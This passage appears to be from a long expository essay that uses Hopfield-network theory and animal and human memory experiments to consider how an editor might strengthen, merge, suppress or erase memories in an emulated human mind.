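Living synapses have limits on their strength, which the Hopfield network leaves out. These limits would stop the duplicated memory from getting ever stronger, but they would not necessarily protect other memories. Storing one memory repeatedly pushes each synapse to its upper or lower limit, depending on the memory, and this erases the changes made when other memories were stored. In a brain, the damage would mostly stay within the regions and cells that hold the duplicated memory.

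### Edalat's square law

How many other memories can a duplicated one withstand? Abbas Edalat, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gave the answer for a single strong memory among ordinary ones. As Edalat (2013), in *Capacity of strong attractor patterns to model behavioural and cognitive prototypes*, puts it, the chance that a neuron goes wrong is about

½ × (1 − erf(d / √(2α)))

where α is the number of memories per neuron and erf is a standard function related to the bell curve. The chance depends only on d/√α. If d doubles, α can quadruple before errors become more common. Edalat proved that the limit for recalling the strong memory is more than d² times the ordinary one. With 1,000 neurons, a memory stored ten times would survive among at least 13,800 others, none of which the network could still recall. In a nearly empty network, it also withstands d times as much random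 firing as an ordinary memory does.

Karandashev and colleagues calculated the limits exactly. A memory of double strength lasts until the network holds about 0.805 memories per neuron, above the 0.55 that the square law guarantees. From triple strength upwards, recall gets steadily worse as the load grows instead of failing abruptly, and it reaches zero at 2(d − 1)²/π memories per neuron, where d is the memory's strength relative to the others.

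Edalat wanted to explain why some habits are so hard to change. His main example is attachment, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby described as the lasting way of relating to other people that children develop with their carers. A child whose cries usually go unanswered learns much the same lesson hundreds of times. Edalat argues that this repetition creates a strong attractor, which later experience with kinder people hardly weakens.

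The comparison is plausible, but any model in which repetition strengthens a memory predicts that much-repeated lessons last. Only the squared relationship is distinctive to Edalat's model, and he offers no measurements of it in people. His proof also covers only one strong memory at a time, while a person has many habits.

Under this law, if someone editing an emulation subtracts a memory once from a network that stored it ten times, nine-tenths of it remains. The editor would need to know the number of repetitions to remove the rest. Subtracting it too many times would turn the valley into a hill, and the network would then move away from that pattern whenever it came near.

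### Unequal memories

Stojnic (2026) confirmed in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* that if a network stores every memory M times, its limit stays at about 0.138 memories per neuron, because signal and crosstalk both grow M-fold. An operator therefore could not make an emulated person's memory more reliable by strengthening all of it equally.

When strengths differ, the network behaves more like biological memory. Karandashev and colleagues treated each memory's strength as a measure of how often it had been presented to the network. However many memories they added, the network never blacked out completely, because it kept those above a critical strength and lost only the rest. But it could recall fewer memories in total than the ordinary network. Earlier remedies for blackout had kept only the newest memories, about 50 in a network of 1,000 neurons, regardless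 of their importance.

If an overloaded emulation worked this way, its memories of commuting to work would outlast its memories of events that happened only once, including many that people value most, such as a child's birth. Those memories would survive only if the person had recalled them often enough, or if intense emotion had made them strong from the start.

### Obsessive memories

People strengthen their own memories by going over them. In *Dreams, Endocannabinoids and Itinerant Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Kinouchi and Kinouchi argue that over-imprinted memories are a more serious problem for brains than parasitic states. They call these memories "obsessive" because most cues retrieve them and they make normal memories less stable. Their examples include traumatic memories, compulsions, catchy tunes and the images people see as they fall asleep after hours of Tetris.

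They also note that when random activity stirs the network, as they suppose happens in dreaming sleep, the network settles in strong memories more often than in weak ones. If settling in a memory strengthened it, the network would settle there even more often, until a single attractor had taken over the whole network. They conclude that dreaming sleep must weaken the memories it reactivates.

The runaway depends on how steeply the chance of a visit rises with a memory's strength. If the chance rose only in proportion to strength, and each visit added the same amount of strength, each memory's share of the visits would settle at some level. One memory would take over only if the chance rose more steeply than that. Kinouchi and Kinouchi do not measure how steeply it rises in brains.

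They simulated how strong memories affect the rest, using a network of 100 units and six memories, three of which were three times as strong as the others. Briefly weakening whatever state the network was in kept its activity moving from one memory to the next, rather like a train of thought, but it circled among the strong memories and did not reach the normal ones. The researchers then also weakened each visited state slowly and permanently. The strong memories lost the most, because the network spent most of its time in them, and eventually it began to visit the normal ones too. The normal memories became more stable for a while, since all six memories shared the same connections. With further weakening they declined again, so here too the treatment has to stop at the right moment.

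Kinouchi and Kinouchi present this as a qualitative model, and its six memories were chosen as an illustration, so they cannot show how common the problem would be. They also acknowledge that neuroscientists had not accepted that brains run Hebb's rule in reverse. The rival view is that sleep strengthens the memories it replays. If that is right, something else must normally prevent the runaway. If an emulation's builders left that out, the emulation could develop intrusive memories that the original person never had, and an editor who strengthened a happy memory to comfort someone might trigger the process.

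### When similar memories fuse

Most repetition in a life is inexact. No two breakfasts are identical, but a thousand of them in the same kitchen have a lot in common. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, studied what happens to such memories. They started from one pattern, the prototype, and made examples of it by flipping each neuron with probability p. The network stored only the examples. Together, n examples support the prototype with a strength of

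n × (1 − 2p)²

With 20 breakfasts and p = 0.15, this comes to 9.8. The network then holds the typical breakfast about as firmly as a memory stored ten times, although it never stored the typical breakfast itself.

The network can no longer recall the individual breakfasts. Suppose it is cued to recall the one at which the toast caught fire. On the neurons where that breakfast differs from the typical one, its own signal has a strength of 1, while the other 19 breakfasts push towards the typical value with a strength of about 6.5. Those neurons flip to the typical value, so the recalled memory no longer includes the fire.

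McAlister and colleagues stored examples of one prototype in a network of 250 neurons, along with up to 1,000 unrelated memories, 29 times the usual limit. With enough examples, the network settled on or very near the prototype from almost every cue, but it settled far away when the examples were few or very noisy. When they stored several prototypes at once, the limit was about 0.138 prototypes per neuron, the same number as the usual limit for individual memories. Far above that limit, extra examples did not help.

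Stojnic has since calculated the limit for any number of examples and any degree of similarity between them. Simulations with 1,000 neurons and 2,000 examples in total closely matched the calculation. If the examples are exact copies, each prototype needs about 14.5 of them, so 138 prototypes fit. If the examples are less faithful, each prototype needs more of them, so fewer prototypes fit. A simpler formula that Elena Agliari and colleagues published earlier in 2026 works well for loosely similar examples but less well for close copies.

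A prototype is technically a parasitic state, but a useful one, and people seem to form something similar. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people can pick out the most typical member of a category. Forgetting individual breakfasts while keeping a general idea of breakfast is ordinary, and few people would mind it. Losing memories of individual visits to a dying parent in the same way would matter more. McAlister and colleagues expect synaptic limits to affect prototypes drastically, but did not test this.

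### Sharing memories between minds

If two copies of a person live apart for a while, they may want to become one person again and remember both lives. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), the best-known proposal for joining minds, Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola discuss linking biological brains directly and through an "exocortex", a prosthetic extension of the brain. They argue that emulations are easier to link. If Albert's and Bob's brains run on the same computer, connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's may be no different from connecting two of Albert's.

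In their most ambitious version, several streams of thought share one store of memories. Each stream has its own short-lived activity, so the streams do not disrupt one another, but all use the same synapses. Whatever one stream learns changes those synapses and becomes available to the rest. They write that building such a store requires combining the synaptic changes from each stream.

Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that nobody knows what kind of merging would leave a mind "sane and functional". A region of cortex has to learn what signals from other regions mean, so a brain and an exocortex would need days, and more likely months or years, to grow together. They also leave open whether memories can move without the values and preferences that go with them, and whether merged minds could separate again.

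Adding up the synaptic changes of strangers like Albert and Bob makes little sense, because their brains use different cells for the same things. Two copies of one person start with the same cells and synaptic strengths, so their changes can at least be added, and the Hopfield network predicts the result.

### A worked example of merging

Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons holds 60 memories when an operator copies it. One copy spends a month in Lisbon and the other in Oslo, and each stores 20 new memories. W₀ is the network's weights at the time of copying, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two copies after the month.

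The operator could add only what each copy has learned:

W₀ + (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀) = W₁ + W₂ − W₀

This gives one network with 100 different memories, all of equal strength. The operator could instead average the two sets of weights, (W₁ + W₂)/2. Both sets contain the 60 old memories, so these keep their full strength. Each new memory is in only one set, so averaging halves its strength.

| | Neurons wrong after the first step, old memories | Neurons wrong after the first step, new memories |
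|---|---|---|
| Either copy before merging | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Adding the changes | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Averaging the weights | 0.007% | 3% |

Averaging the two copies counts their shared past twice. Even at an error rate of 3%, the errors would build up as they do in a blackout. The new memories in this mixture have no attractors under the equation that Karandashev and colleagues derived for memories of unequal strength. The merged person would remember life before the copying better than either copy did, but could not retain a memory of Lisbon or Oslo.

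To add only the changes, the operator needs W₀, so someone has to keep a snapshot from the moment of copying. Even with the snapshot, merging too many copies would exceed the network's capacity. Three copies with 20 new memories each bring the total to 120. A fourth brings it to 140, which is over the limit of 138, and recall of all the memories could then fail, including the childhood memories that all four copies share.

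Repeated merging can also create obsessive memories. If the operator adds the copies' full sets of weights together without halving them, each round of copying and merging doubles the strength of every memory formed before that round. After five rounds, the oldest memories are 32 times as strong as the newest.

### What adding the changes gets wrong

Adding the copies' weight changes together works for learning but not for forgetting. Suppose that during the month each copy loses 10% of the strength of its old memories. Adding the changes counts that loss twice, so the merged network loses 20%. If each copy had lost 60%, the old memories would end up at −20% of their original strength, which would push the network away from them. Averaging handles forgetting correctly, since the average of two networks that have each lost 10% has also lost 10%. A good method would therefore have to separate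 what the copies had learned from what they had forgotten, which a list of changed weights does not do.

The copies may also have learned the same thing. If both watched the same film, the merged network stores it twice. If both kept the same morning routine, their 60 or so similar mornings would tend to fuse into a prototype, and the person might not be able to tell which mornings happened in which city.

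A further objection is that brains learn differently from the Hopfield network. In the network, a memory adds the same amount to each connection whatever else is stored, so changes from one copy fit into the other. The 2025 blog post *Mind uploading and continuity* points out that learning in a brain alters synapses relative to their current state. Once two copies have diverged, the same change may therefore have a different effect in each. The post suggests recording the signals from one copy's senses and playing them to the other. That would avoid the problem, but a month of memories would take a month of experience to transfer, and the second copy would feel its body doing things it had not decided to do. Adding the changes would probably do less harm if the copies had been apart for only an hour or so.

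*A Federated Many-to-One Hopfield model for associative Neural Networks* (Alessandrelli, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes a working method for merging memory networks, though its purpose is to let several organisations learn from their combined data without showing it to one another. Each organisation's network stores noisy examples and sends only its weights to a central server, which combines them. To find the patterns behind the combined weights, the server runs several networks on them, linked in a way that discourages them from settling in the same pattern. It then filters out duplicates and parasitic states.

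The method recovers patterns from weights alone, which is what an editor without a list of someone's memories would need. But it assumes that the weights are a Hebbian sum, and it recovers the prototypes behind the examples, whereas a person merging with their copy would want their memories of particular days. The filter for duplicates would also be risky, because it treats two patterns as the same if they differ on fewer than a quarter of their neurons. That is safe for random patterns, but memories of two Christmases with the same relatives might well be that similar, and the server would then discard one.

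These examples all treat the brain as a single network, which probably exaggerates the harm from averaging. New memories depend more on the hippocampus than old ones do, so Lisbon and Oslo may share a network mainly with each other. To the extent that they do, averaging weakens their signal and their crosstalk together, and recall suffers less. But the operator would also have to keep the parts of each memory linked across brain regions. If a merge worked in the hippocampus but failed in the cortex, the person could remember a scene from Oslo without knowing what it was about.

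Sotala and Valpola ask whether merged copies could separate again. In the simple network, they could at first. Someone who had kept a record of the changes from Oslo could subtract them and get the Lisbon copy back exactly. In a brain, whatever the merged person learned afterwards would build on both months, so subtracting one month would damage that later learning.

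## Animal experiments that implant, silence or erase a memory

To change one memory in an emulation, an editor would first have to find it. Neuroscientists have the same problem with living brains. The German biologist Richard Semon coined the word "engram" in 1904, but according to *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* (2025), researchers largely gave up looking for engrams after the psychologist Karl Lashley failed to find any in rats. Researchers can now find part of an engram by marking the cells that are active while an animal learns something. By controlling those cells or their synapses, they have given mice false memories, made real ones unavailable and brought lost ones back.

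### Tagging the cells that hold a memory

Most of these experiments use c-fos, a gene that a neuron switches on for a while after firing heavily. Researchers breed mice in which c-fos also starts production of a helper protein. They then inject a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin, a channel from algae that makes a neuron fire when blue light hits it. The helper protein turns on the virus's gene, so only recently active neurons make the channel. The antibiotic doxycycline blocks this step. Researchers remove it from the mice's food about a day before training and put it back afterwards, so that only neurons active in that window are tagged. Light from an optical fibre in the brain can then make the tagged neurons fire. Other light-sensitive proteins let researchers silence neurons instead.

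Researchers usually teach the mice to fear something, because mice learn fear in minutes and show it clearly. A mouse that has received mild shocks in a box will freeze when it returns there, and the researchers measure how much of the time it stays still.

*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) summarises two early experiments that tested whether tagged cells matter for recall. Xu Liu and colleagues tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, while mice learned to fear a box. Stimulating those cells later was enough to trigger the fear. Christine Denny and colleagues silenced tagged cells while mice recalled a frightening box, and the mice showed less fear.

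Silencing is the mildest of these methods because it changes no synapses. An emulation's operator could silence a memory by holding chosen neurons at rest, and could end the suppression at any time by releasing them. Until then, any other memory that used those neurons would also be impaired.

Tagging would also be much easier in software. A mouse's tags cover one brain region and everything the animal did during a day or so, whereas a computer could record every neuron that fired during a particular minute. Like snapshots, though, this record would not cover the person's life before the scan.

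### Giving a mouse a false memory

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a box in which nothing bad had happened to them. The researchers tagged the dentate gyrus cells that were active while the mice explored box A. The next day they shocked the mice in box B, which looked different, while using light to make the tagged cells fire. The mice froze when they were put back in box A, but in a third box they froze no more than untrained mice would.

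The first test compared eight mice with six controls whose tagged cells made a fluorescent protein but no light-sensitive channel. In the second, all the mice had visited box C before the shocks, so both boxes were familiar. Eleven mice again froze in A but not in C. The effect did not appear in the two control groups, twelve mice without the channel and nine that had it but received no light. When the researchers later shone the light in another box, the experimental mice froze about 25% of the time. Mice with a false fear of one chamber also avoided it when they could choose between two.

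The false memory weakened the real one. When returned to box B, where they had been shocked, the experimental mice froze less than mice that had received no light during training. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that the two boxes competed for association with the shock, or that the artificial activity disturbed the animals' perception of box B. An editor who implanted a memory during a real event could therefore weaken the person's memory of that event.

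The method failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The overlap between the cells activated by box A and those activated by box C was about 1% in the dentate gyrus and about 30% in CA1. The researchers think CA1 may rely more on the timing of activity than on which cells are active. If so, someone editing an emulation's memories would have to reproduce the timing of the firing as well as activate the right cells.

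The 2013 experiment used real shocks, but Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) replaced both the odour and the shocks with stimulation in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*. They first used light to activate one glomerulus, a cluster in the smell system that receives fibres from a single type of odour receptor, and paired the light with shocks. The mice then avoided acetophenone, an odour that activates the same glomerulus, although they had never smelled it during training. The researchers then replaced the shocks by stimulating pathways to the ventral tegmental area, a region deep in the brain that helps to signal whether events are good or bad (Scientific American, *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created*). Stimulating one pathway made the mice avoid the odour, and stimulating another made them approach it.

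The mice learned only when the two signals occurred together, and they did not respond in the same way to a different odour. The artificial memory also depended on the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in real fear memories. These controls make a general change in mood an unlikely explanation for the result.

Both teams made cells fire and let the animals' own plasticity form the memory, rather than editing synapses directly. An editor could do the same with an emulation by feeding current into chosen neurons, without knowing the right value for any synapse. But the artificial shock works by activating a pathway for aversion, so it would presumably feel bad, and implanting an unpleasant memory this way might hurt as much as a real event.

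Vetere and colleagues also had an advantage that an editor would rarely have. A given type of odour receptor sends its fibres to nearly the same place in every mouse, so they knew in advance which cells to stimulate. The memory of an event such as a friend's wedding has no comparable location shared across people. Both false memories also consisted of a single association, between a place or smell and something good or bad. The mice could not say whether they remembered a shock in box A or only found the box frightening.

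### Weakening a memory and restoring it

In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) changed the strength of synapses more directly. Rapid bursts of stimulation can produce long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in synaptic strength. Slow stimulation can produce long-term depression (LTD), a lasting decrease.

The researchers gave rats a light-sensitive channel in the fibres that carry sound information to the amygdala. They then delivered pulses of light to these fibres before each shock, in place of a tone. The rats had already learned to press a lever for a reward, and after this training they pressed much less when the light came on, a sign of fear. In brain slices from trained rats, the synapses had grown stronger. The ratio of two currents used to measure synaptic strength was 4.4, compared with 2.1 in rats that had received the light and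 shocks at separate times.

Twelve rats then went through a sequence of treatments:

1. Fifteen minutes of light at one pulse a second, to produce LTD. The next day the rats no longer showed fear.
2. Five bursts at 100 pulses a second, to produce LTP. The next day the fear was back.
3. The slow light again, and the fear disappeared.
4. The bursts again, and it returned.

The bursts could have created new fear instead of restoring the old memory. To check, the researchers gave the bursts to nine untrained rats, which showed no fear. After training and LTD, the same rats did respond to the bursts, so some part of the memory must have survived the weakening.

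To see how this could happen, suppose a synapse has a strength of 1.0 before training and 2.0 after it, and the rat shows fear if the strength is above 1.8. In recordings from anaesthetised rats, the slow light reduced the response to 82% of its earlier level and the bursts raised it to 118%. With those changes, the trained synapse would fall to 1.64, below the threshold, and then rise to 1.94. An untrained synapse would reach only 1.18 after the same bursts. Weakening all the synapses by the same proportion would not remove the difference that training had made between them. Nabavi and colleagues similarly propose that training strengthens a particular subset of inputs, but they think it may also cause changes that LTP alone doesn't.

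In an emulation, an editor could do the equivalent of the slow light by multiplying every weight in a bundle of connections by 0.82. The person might lose access to a memory at once, but the editor would only have suppressed it. To erase it, the editor would have to return each synapse to the strength it had before the lesson, which requires a snapshot from that time or a good estimate of those strengths.

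The rats could also lose their fear through extinction, in which the signal is repeated many times without a shock. Inducing LTP after extinction did not bring the fear back. This supports the view that extinction leaves the old synapses strong and adds new learning that suppresses the fear. A rat that shows no fear may therefore have either weakened synapses or strong synapses and new learning that suppresses the fear, and an editor would need to make a different change in each case to restore it.

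Few of these experiments looked for damage to other memories. *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* (2021) did, using a similar method. LTD a day after training sharply reduced the animals' fear of a tone for up to 14 days but didn't affect their fear of the box where they were trained. LTP again restored the fear of the tone. The unchanged fear of the box is encouraging, but a tone and a box reach the amygdala by partly different routes. Weakening one memory of a person's voice without affecting another memory of the same voice would be a harder test.

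A newer experiment, *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient* (2025), combined this technique with tagging. Strengthening the inputs to amygdala cells that had been active in a neutral box did not make mice afraid of it. When the researchers had also tagged cells that responded to a shock, strengthening the inputs made the mice fear the box, and light pulsed once a second returned freezing to its baseline. The difference may come from where the cells send their signals. Cells tagged in the neutral box had more connections to a region involved in reward and fewer to a known fear centre. Raising the right number of weights in the right region would therefore not be enough to give an emulation a particular memory, because the effect also depends on what those cells connect to.

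### Shrinking the synapses of a skill

Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on the receiving neuron that usually grow when the synapse gets stronger. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues built a protein that collects at recently enlarged spines and makes them shrink under blue light. They trained mice to stay on a rotarod, a turning rod that unpractised mice soon fall off, and then shone the light on the motor cortex. The mice lost much of what they had learned.

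*The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that the light worked immediately or one day after training but not after two days. The researchers' explanation is that by the second day the protein marked spines that had grown spontaneously, so the light no longer hit the ones that training had enlarged. If so, the failure doesn't show that the skill had become permanent. Erasing a skill this way requires marking the right spines as well as shrinking them.

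Of the erasure experiments, this one best shows that erasure can be specific to one skill. The mice kept a different skill they had learned earlier, according to *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*. The rotarod skill also survived when the researchers shrank spines that a different motor task had enlarged in the same region.

The experiment also gives some idea of how many synapses an editor would have to change. UNC School of Medicine's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light* reports that the labelled spines were in 10–20% of neurons, with about 100 in each. That is 100,000 to 200,000 spines in a patch of 10,000 neurons. Neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that researchers have mapped average about 4,400 synapses each. If the same average holds here, the labelled spines make up less than half a percent of the patch's synapses. An editor with a list of the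 right synapses could change them in a moment, but changing the same number at random would almost certainly fail to erase the skill.

The protein can shrink a spine but not restore it, so the researchers could not switch the skill back on as Nabavi's team did with a memory. Someone editing an emulation could reverse the change if they saved the old weights before resetting them. The memory would be gone from the running emulation, but the saved weights could be used to restore it.

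Losing a skill also doesn't prove that every trace of it is gone. Motor skills involve the cerebellum and other regions outside the cortex, which the light did not reach. A stricter test would compare how fast the treated mice relearn the task with how fast untrained mice learn it.

### Amnesia with the trace intact

The best evidence that a memory can survive apparent forgetting comes from mice with drug-induced amnesia. For some hours after an animal learns something, its brain has to make new proteins to stabilise the memory. If a drug such as anisomycin blocks protein production during this time, the animal remembers little the next day. For decades, researchers took this to mean that the memory trace had never become permanent.

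Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues at MIT tested this in 2015. They tagged dentate gyrus cells while mice received shocks in a box, then injected ten mice with salt water and eight with anisomycin. The next day the anisomycin group froze much less in the box. A day later the researchers put all the mice in a different, safe box and turned on the light. Both groups froze by similar amounts.

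| | Normal memory (salt water) | Amnesia (anisomycin) |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses onto tagged cells | Stronger than those onto neighbouring cells | No stronger |
| Spines on tagged cells | More than on neighbouring cells | No more |
| Connections to tagged cells in the next region | More likely than to untagged cells | Equally favoured |
| Freezing in the box where the shocks happened | Strong | Weak |
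| Freezing when light activates the tagged cells | Clear | Similar |

Mice that had tagged cells but had never been shocked did not freeze under the light, so the stimulation was not frightening in itself. The result also held when mice had learned to fear a tone and the tagged cells were in the amygdala. But one session of light did not cure the amnesia. When the mice returned to the original box the next day, the anisomycin group still froze less.

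Ryan's team concluded that a memory lies in the pattern of connections between its cells, and that stronger synapses mainly let natural cues reach those cells. This fits Nabavi's result, in which weakening synapses made a memory unavailable without destroying it. But light forces cells to fire much harder than a cue does, so differences in synaptic strength too small to detect might also have been enough for recall. In *Silent memory engrams* (2017), Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues found that weak light produced only partial recall, which either account could explain. They used the term "silent engram" for a trace that light can activate but natural cues cannot. Such traces lasted at least eight days, and natural cues worked again after the researchers made the tagged cells produce more of an enzyme that increases the number of spines.

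If the connections do carry most of the information, a map of them would preserve more of a person than the fly models suggest. An emulation built from the map with every synapse at the same strength might contain many silent engrams. The person would then wake with severe amnesia, though strengthening the right synapses might later revive memories.

A similar approach has worked in mice with a form of Alzheimer's disease. According to *Optogenetics* (2022), Roy and colleagues recovered lost memories in the early stage by stimulating tagged cells. Using light to produce LTP at the inputs to these cells restored their spines and the animals' long-term memory. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* (2026) cautions that light stimulation also changes the excitability of nearby untagged neurons, so the tagged cells may not account for the whole improvement. Researchers could avoid this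 problem in an emulation by changing only the tagged cells' inputs.

Because silent engrams can remain after a memory seems to be gone, an editor checking an erasure would have to activate the relevant cells directly and see whether the memory came back. Researchers do much the same when they probe artificial networks for facts that were supposed to have been removed.

### Opening a memory by recalling it

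In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux found that an old memory can become fragile again. They taught rats that a tone came before a shock. A day later they played the tone once and infused anisomycin into the rats' amygdalas. When the rats next heard the tone, they froze much less than rats that had received an inactive fluid. The drug had no effect if the rats had not heard the tone before the infusion, or if the infusion came six hours after the tone. It also reduced freezing when the memory was two weeks old.

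On the usual account, recall can start the breakdown of some proteins that keep synapses strong. Reconsolidation then requires the neuron to replace them within a few hours, so a drug that blocks protein production interrupts it. The process may exist so that recall can update a memory with new information.

Ryan's team tested whether the interrupted memory was gone. After mice had recalled a frightening box, the team gave 11 of them anisomycin and 11 others salt water. The anisomycin group later froze less in the box, but they froze again when light activated the tagged cells. At least in this case, interrupting reconsolidation had suppressed the memory without erasing it.

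Other laboratories have had trouble producing the amnesia at all. In 2021 Laura Luyten and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium published seven experiments with rats that had learned to fear a tone. Four used propranolol, a heart drug that doctors have tried for traumatic memories in people, and the others used rapamycin, anisomycin or cycloheximide, all of which interfere with protein production. None of the drugs reduced fear of the tone when the rats were tested later, although checks showed that the drugs were active in their bodies. The team injected the drugs into the body, while Nader's had put anisomycin directly into the amygdala, so the experiments don't refute his, but they suggest that the effect is less dependable than the many published successes imply.

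Replication has also been a problem for a method that uses no drugs. Marie Monfils and colleagues reported in 2009 that playing the tone once, waiting, and then playing it many times without a shock prevented fear from returning. Luyten and Tom Beckers repeated the procedure in a preregistered 2017 study and could not reproduce the benefit.

Defenders of reconsolidation reply that recall does not always destabilise a memory. The memory may be too strong or too old, or the reminder may contain nothing new. This is plausible, but it makes failed experiments hard to interpret. Researchers usually infer that a memory was destabilised because the treatment worked, so they can explain any failure by saying that the memory was not destabilised.

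An emulation would have reconsolidation only if its builders included the underlying chemistry or a rule that imitates it. An editor who can write synaptic weights could change a memory without reconsolidation, but could use it to find the memory. If the emulation's software recorded which synapses had become unstable, the editor could ask the person to recall an event and then check which synapses were listed. Every snapshot would also have to include this record. Otherwise, pausing an emulation just after it had recalled something and restarting it from the saved weights might stop the memory from settling properly.

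### PKMζ and the search for a memory eraser

The proteins at a synapse break down within days, weeks or at most months, as Quanta Magazine's *The molecular bond that helps secure your memories* (2025) explains, so a memory that lasts for years must outlast them. The neuroscientist Todd Sacktor has long argued that an enzyme called PKMζ (PKM-zeta) makes this possible by keeping synapses strong. Unlike most enzymes in its family, PKMζ stays active without a continuing signal.

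In 2006 Sacktor, André Fenton and colleagues trained rats to avoid the part of a rotating platform where they received shocks, then injected ZIP, a small protein fragment designed to block PKMζ, into the hippocampus. ZIP removed the memory even when it was a month old, and the memory did not return after the drug wore off. Other teams got similar results with other memories, including taste aversions.

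The case for PKMζ weakened in 2013, when two groups reported that mice bred to lack the enzyme learned and remembered normally. ZIP still reversed LTP in these mice, so it must have been acting on something other than PKMζ.

Sacktor and his colleagues answered that the mutant mice had a substitute for PKMζ. *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory* (2016) showed that ZIP also blocks a closely related enzyme, PKCι/λ, which becomes persistently active in the mutants. A molecule that stops cells from making PKMζ impaired lasting LTP and spatial memory in normal mice but not in the mutants, while a drug that blocks PKCι/λ impaired them in the mutants but not in normal mice. These results answer the objection from the mutants well, but they don't show that ZIP is a precise tool. In the same year, Clayton Dickson's laboratory in Canada found that ZIP silences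 activity in the hippocampus, which could disrupt memory in other ways.

Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, studied KIBRA, a protein that holds PKMζ at strengthened synapses. They used two different inhibitors to stop the proteins from binding. Both inhibitors reversed established LTP and disrupted long-term spatial memory without measurably changing ordinary synaptic transmission. Neither affected memory in mice that lacked PKMζ, whereas ZIP had disrupted memory even in such mice.

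The proposed mechanism is a cluster of several KIBRA and PKMζ molecules. When one molecule breaks down, the rest of the cluster binds a new one, so the cluster lasts longer than any one molecule. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, predicted the cluster's structure with AlphaFold 3, an AI system for modelling proteins. They then injected mice with ζ-stat, an inhibitor that should keep pairs of molecules from joining into larger clusters. Five treated mice lost a four-week-old memory of a shock zone, while five untreated mice kept it. The mice were tested two days after the injection, when the drug had left the brain, so it had not only blocked recall temporarily.

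In another experiment, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) removed both PKMζ and its substitute, PKCι/λ, from mice. They conclude in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* that lasting LTP and spatial memory need atypical PKC enzymes.

The case is now much stronger than it was in 2013, although much of the evidence comes from Sacktor and his collaborators, and the ζ-stat test was small. Hsieh and colleagues also did not tag cells and stimulate them after giving the drug. If the connections between cells survived, the mice may have had a silent engram rather than an erased memory.

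These drugs would be very imprecise for editing a person's memories, because they act on strengthened synapses throughout the region they reach, whichever memory those synapses serve. The equivalent in an emulation would be to reset every strengthened synapse in the hippocampus to its ordinary strength. That might remove the memory of an assault along with every other memory that depended on those synapses. Too much of the maintaining protein can also impair memory. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* (2026) reports that mice with about 2.5 times the normal amount of KIBRA in certain neurons had poor spatial memory, as did animals with too little.

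An emulation could do without this machinery, because a number in a computer's memory stays the same unless the program changes it. If the builders modelled it anyway for fidelity, a wrong setting for how fast new molecules join the clusters could make the person lose memories throughout the brain over a few simulated days.

### Childhood memories

Most of these memories were days or weeks old, and researchers had created them in a session or two. A few experiments test memories from infancy, which mice, like people, mostly forget. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) describes mice that received shocks in a box at 17 days old, while researchers tagged the cells that were active. At 63 days, in adulthood, reactivating those cells with light made the mice freeze in a different box. Light did not have this effect on mice that had visited the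 first box without shocks, so the forgotten memory had lasted through adolescence.

An emulated adult might therefore contain traces of early events that the person has never been able to recall. An editor who strengthened synapses to improve the person's memory could bring back some of these memories, including frightening ones, without knowing they were there.

*Positive early-life olfactory memory is rooted in the olfactory bulb* (2026) concerns a pleasant memory, which is rarer in this research. Young mice were exposed to an odour in an enriched environment with more to explore, and they still liked it as adults. When researchers silenced neurons that had formed just after the mice were born, the adults spent less time investigating the odour. The effect was small and the statistical evidence was weak. With 30 mice, a test that counted only a decrease gave a p-value of 0.031. A test for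 a change in either direction would give about 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The hippocampus of a mouse also keeps adding neurons in adulthood, and these change the mouse's older memories. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* summarises experiments in which new neurons rewired the circuits that held a memory, and the mice gradually came to fear similar boxes as well as the original one. Preventing new neurons from growing kept the memory precise, while encouraging their growth made it generalise sooner. Scientists disagree about how many new neurons adult humans grow. If the number matters, the builders of an emulation would affect how its memories aged by deciding whether to simulate this growth, even if nobody ever edited a synapse.

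## Human experiments on interference, suppression and weakened memories

Experiments on people are less direct than those on mice, because researchers cannot tag a healthy person's memory cells and switch them off with light. Instead, psychologists change what people learn, recall or try not to think about, and then test what they remember. Unlike mice, people can also describe a memory and say whether it still upsets them.

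### How memories interfere

Old learning can hinder new learning, as when an old password comes to mind instead of the current one. In 1957 the psychologist Benton Underwood compared experiments in which people learned a list of words or syllables and tried to recall it a day later. People who had learned no earlier lists recalled about three-quarters of the list, while those who had already learned twenty or so recalled less than a fifth.

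New learning can also make older learning harder to recall. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Underwood taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, and then gave each syllable a new adjective. After 20 rounds with the new pairs, people could recall only about half of the original adjectives.

The losses came from competition among similar memories, since twenty short lists cannot have filled anyone's brain. Interference can therefore be severe in a memory that is nowhere near overload. The losses were also gradual, unlike the blackout of an overloaded Hopfield network.

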